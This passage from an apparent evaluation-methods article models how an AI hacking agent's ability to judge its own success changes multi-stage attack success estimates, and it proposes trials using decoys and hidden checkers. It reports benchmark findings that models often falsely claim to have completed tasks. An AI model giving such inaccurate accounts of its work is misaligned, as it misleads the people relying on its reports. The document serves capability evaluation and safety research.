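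When s equals f, the agent accepts successes and failures equally often, so checking is useless and the agent is in effect picking a try at random. Then a = s, and the formula becomes p(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), which can't exceed p however many tries the agent gets. The patch reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues studied were close to this. If a hacking agent accepted 72% of both successes and failures, it would complete a stage within five tries just under 30% of the time and four stages 0.80% of the time, slightly less often than if it submitted every first try.

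### Repairs, shared causes and restarts

The model is pessimistic because it counts every accepted failure as ruining the task. A later step often exposes the mistake, and the agent can then go back and use its remaining tries. If this happened for 80% of accepted failures, the effective false acceptance rate would fall from 20% to 4% at every stage except the last, which has no later step to expose a mistake. With s = 0.9, the chance of completing all four stages would rise from 14% to 26%.

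Feedback can be less valuable when tries are correlated. In an extreme case, every try works on 30% of targets and no try works on the rest. Five tries then complete a stage 30% of the time, whether the signal is perfect or has s = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Feedback makes no difference here because all tries on a given target have the same result. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar example, in which one hidden cause determines the result of every attempt at two milestones, to show that an average success rate is not a safe upper limit.

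In less extreme cases, later acceptances become less reliable. Suppose the agent has a 55% chance per try on half the targets and 5% on the other half, which still averages 30%. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, 66% of the successes it accepts on the first try are real. On the fifth try only 31% are, because the targets it is still trying are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern in their programming tests. When they assumed that the harm from a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they tested. An intruder who risks exposure with each false success might also do better to give up early.

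Mistakes of judgement can be correlated too. If the agent ran two independent checks and required both to pass, s would fall to 0.81 and f to 0.04, and the chance of completing four stages would rise from 14% to 26%. If the second check made the same mistakes as the first, the chance would stay at 14%.

Restarting helps a lot if the agent knows it should restart. An agent with a 14% chance of completing the whole task has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, compared with 96% if it had a perfect signal. But an agent that leaves with the wrong database won't start again, because it believes it has finished. A criminal attacking many companies doesn't need to know which attempts worked, because trying five companies gives the same 53% chance of at least one success.

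### The direction of the error

A chained estimate can be too high or too low, depending on how the stage trials differ from the real attack. The table shows the example for an agent working alone with the weak check (s = 0.9, f = 0.2) and for an attacker with reliable checks.

| How the stage trials run | Chained estimate | Compared with the agent alone (14.0%) | Compared with the attacker (47.9%) |
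|---|---|---|---|
| Five tries, success announced | 47.9% | 3.4 times too high | Correct |
| Five tries, agent judges for itself | 14.0% | Correct | 3.4 times too low |
| One try, no confirmation | 0.81% | 17 times too low | 59 times too low |

If the agent is told when it succeeds in the trials but wouldn't be told in the real world, the product overstates what it can do alone. This error is on the cautious side for an argument that the agent lacks the capability. An evaluator who found a low enough figure with this feedback could add that the figure would probably be even lower in real conditions.

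The bottom row shows how an inability argument can go wrong. A trial that allows one unconfirmed try measures p and leaves out what an attacker gains by checking the result and trying again. Even with the weak check, the true figure is 17 times the estimate. Human help has the same effect. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, reviewed results between stages.

An evaluator also can't count on the first kind of error to make the whole estimate cautious. Højmark and colleagues found that fixed milestones tend to shift the product in the opposite direction. The two errors might roughly cancel, but nobody has measured both on the same task.

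The agent's judgement at the last stage hardly matters for harms that happen as soon as a try works, such as deleting records or crashing a server. In the example, the chance of such harm at that stage is 64.4% whatever the recognition rate, because a missed success still does the damage and only a false acceptance can stop the agent too early. An agent that never accepted anything would score zero in the model but have an 83.2% chance of doing the damage over five tries. This doesn't apply to stealing a particular document, because the thief has to know which file to take.

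### A case that missing feedback matters greatly

One argument that announced success badly inflates test results is that agents judge their own success poorly, a real attack requires many such judgements, and the errors multiply. This argument has support from *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 AI models without any success signal on 1,000 household tasks in simulated homes, such as turning on a lamp. The agents saw only what a camera at their position would show, and had to end each task with a report on its state. A program then scored separately whether the task was complete and whether the report was correct.

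The published figures give rough values for both rates. The recognition rate is the share of completed tasks that ended with a correct report. The false acceptance rate is a range because some false reports may belong to tasks the agent had completed.

| Model | Tasks completed | Recognition rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 98% | 55–58% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 81% | 18–35% |
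| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 85% | 70–76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 84% | 88–93% |

With rates like Gemini's (s = 0.98 and f = 0.56), the agent in the worked example would complete one stage 43% of the time. It would complete all four stages 3.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% if success were announced. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, accepted failures at least as often as successes, so its judgement would add nothing. Missed successes were a serious problem for other models. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 tasks but never submitted a report in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps.

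These rates are probably too pessimistic for hacking. Agents had to submit a report, and between 65% and 88% of the false claims of success, depending on the model, came when the agent had made no progress. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent might have been using the report just to end the task. One of the eight types of task asked only about an object's state, such as whether it was on or off, so a wrong answer was a misreading rather than a false claim of completion. A hacking agent can also usually run another command to check its work, whereas these agents had to judge from pictures.

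The argument also depends heavily on p. If each try had a 90% chance of working instead of 30%, an agent with Gemini's rates would complete four stages 78% of the time, and even an agent that accepted 72% of both successes and failures would complete them 65% of the time. An agent that seldom fails has few failures to accept, so missing feedback makes the biggest proportional difference for weaker agents, which inability arguments are usually about.

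Long tasks partly offset this advantage of stronger agents. With p = 0.9, s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, an agent would complete four stages 91% of the time but 32 stages only 46% of the time. With a perfect signal, it would complete 32 stages almost every time. The 46% figure assumes that all 32 stages are ambiguous and that no later stage exposes an earlier mistake, neither of which seems likely in an office network.

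### A case that it matters little

The opposing argument is that it is clear whether most steps in an attack have worked, as with a login, and that a person can judge the rest. In the example, the chance of finishing would be 47.9% if all four stages had a perfect signal, and 35% if one of them had the weak check instead. If a person reviewed that stage and accepted only 2% of failures as successes, the chance would be 44%, and an estimate of 47.9% would be close enough for almost any purpose.

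Recent models can also often finish physical tasks without being told when they have succeeded. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, including stacking and handing over objects. A hidden program judged the result and never reported it to the agent. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 49.3%, although agents sometimes misjudged whether they had finished. No version of the test announced success, so nobody knows how much higher the scores would have been if it had.

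This argument is weakest when a single stage is designed to deceive. Suppose three stages are clear, but the fourth shows the agent a convincing decoy each time a try fails, so that it accepts 90% of failed tries, the same rate as for successful ones. The chance of finishing falls to 17%, about a third of what it would be with four clear stages. Adding clear stages elsewhere doesn't recover the loss, and if the decoy comes at the end, there is no later stage to expose it.

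Both arguments therefore depend less on how many steps are unclear than on whether a failed step can look successful until the end of the attack. The estimate from announced trials needs only a small correction if failures become apparent sooner, but it could be several times too high for an agent working alone if they don't. An attacker who found a reliable test for decoys would recover most of the difference.

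### Trials that would measure recognition

The most direct test is to run the same stage with and without the success signal. Each pair of runs should start from the same state and have the same limits on time and tries. At the success rates in the example, 83.2% and 61.1%, about 65 runs of each version would have an 80% chance of showing the difference.

McFadyen and colleagues did this for submitted answers in five tests, though not for AISI's simulated network. Chen and colleagues made a narrower change in household tasks, telling the agent when an object was out of reach or its path was blocked, but not whether it had finished. This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate by 13.9 percentage points and its rate of completion with a correct report by 13.0. But better information about individual actions does not necessarily help an agent judge the result. The share of tasks in which Claude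 Sonnet 4 made a false report fell by 23 percentage points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and its rate of completion with a correct report rose by only 0.9 points.

A message can also change an agent's behaviour simply by interrupting it. *Beyond End-to-End Success* separates this effect from that of the message's content by comparing matched runs that received, at the same point, either useful information or an irrelevant message of the same length. The first attempt revealed little because both runs got far enough to receive the message in only two of five pairs. An evaluator testing an announcement at stage three first has to make sure that enough runs reach that stage.

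In a second design, the agent must declare whether it has succeeded, and a hidden program checks whether the declaration is correct. *CodeActionBench* and the household test both do this, and it would be easy to add to most hacking tests. The instructions should treat "I failed" and "I can't tell" as acceptable answers, since an agent that can finish only by claiming success will claim it. A program should do the checking wherever possible, because *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that language model judges took longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. Evaluators should also record harmful events separately from the final result. Lyu and colleagues score four of their 25 tasks by whether a certain event happened at any point in the run, and this method would also suit harms that the agent doesn't notice.

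Decoys would let an evaluator measure false acceptance where it is probably highest. The evaluator could build two versions of a company database, one with the data the agent is looking for and one with plausible fake data, and randomly assign one to each run. The agent would have to say which it had found. The test would then measure how often the agent recognizes the real data and how often it accepts the fake data as real. The evaluator should report the two rates separately, because the share of decoys in the test is not evidence of how many a real intruder would meet. ATOBench did the reverse by disguising successful attacks as failures. No published evaluation seems to have used decoys to measure how often an agent accepts a failed attack as a success.

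The last design changes which transcripts the second stage continues from. Højmark and colleagues continued only from those with a correct answer. To include mistakes of judgement, an evaluator would continue from everything the agent had accepted, right or wrong. In the worked example, 100 runs of the first stage would produce about 61 real successes and 32 accepted failures, and each second-stage run would start from one of these 93, chosen at random. The runs that began with a failure would show how often the agent notices the problem and goes back. This is the repair rate, which is only a guess in the simple model.

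Measuring the two rates precisely would take many runs. In 100 single tries at a stage with p = 0.3, about 30 would succeed and 70 would fail. If the agent accepted 14 of the 70 failures, the best estimate of f would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 31%. If the same uncertainty applied to all four stages, the chance of completing the task could be anywhere from 8% to 21%, even with p and s known exactly, and an inability argument would have to use the higher figure.
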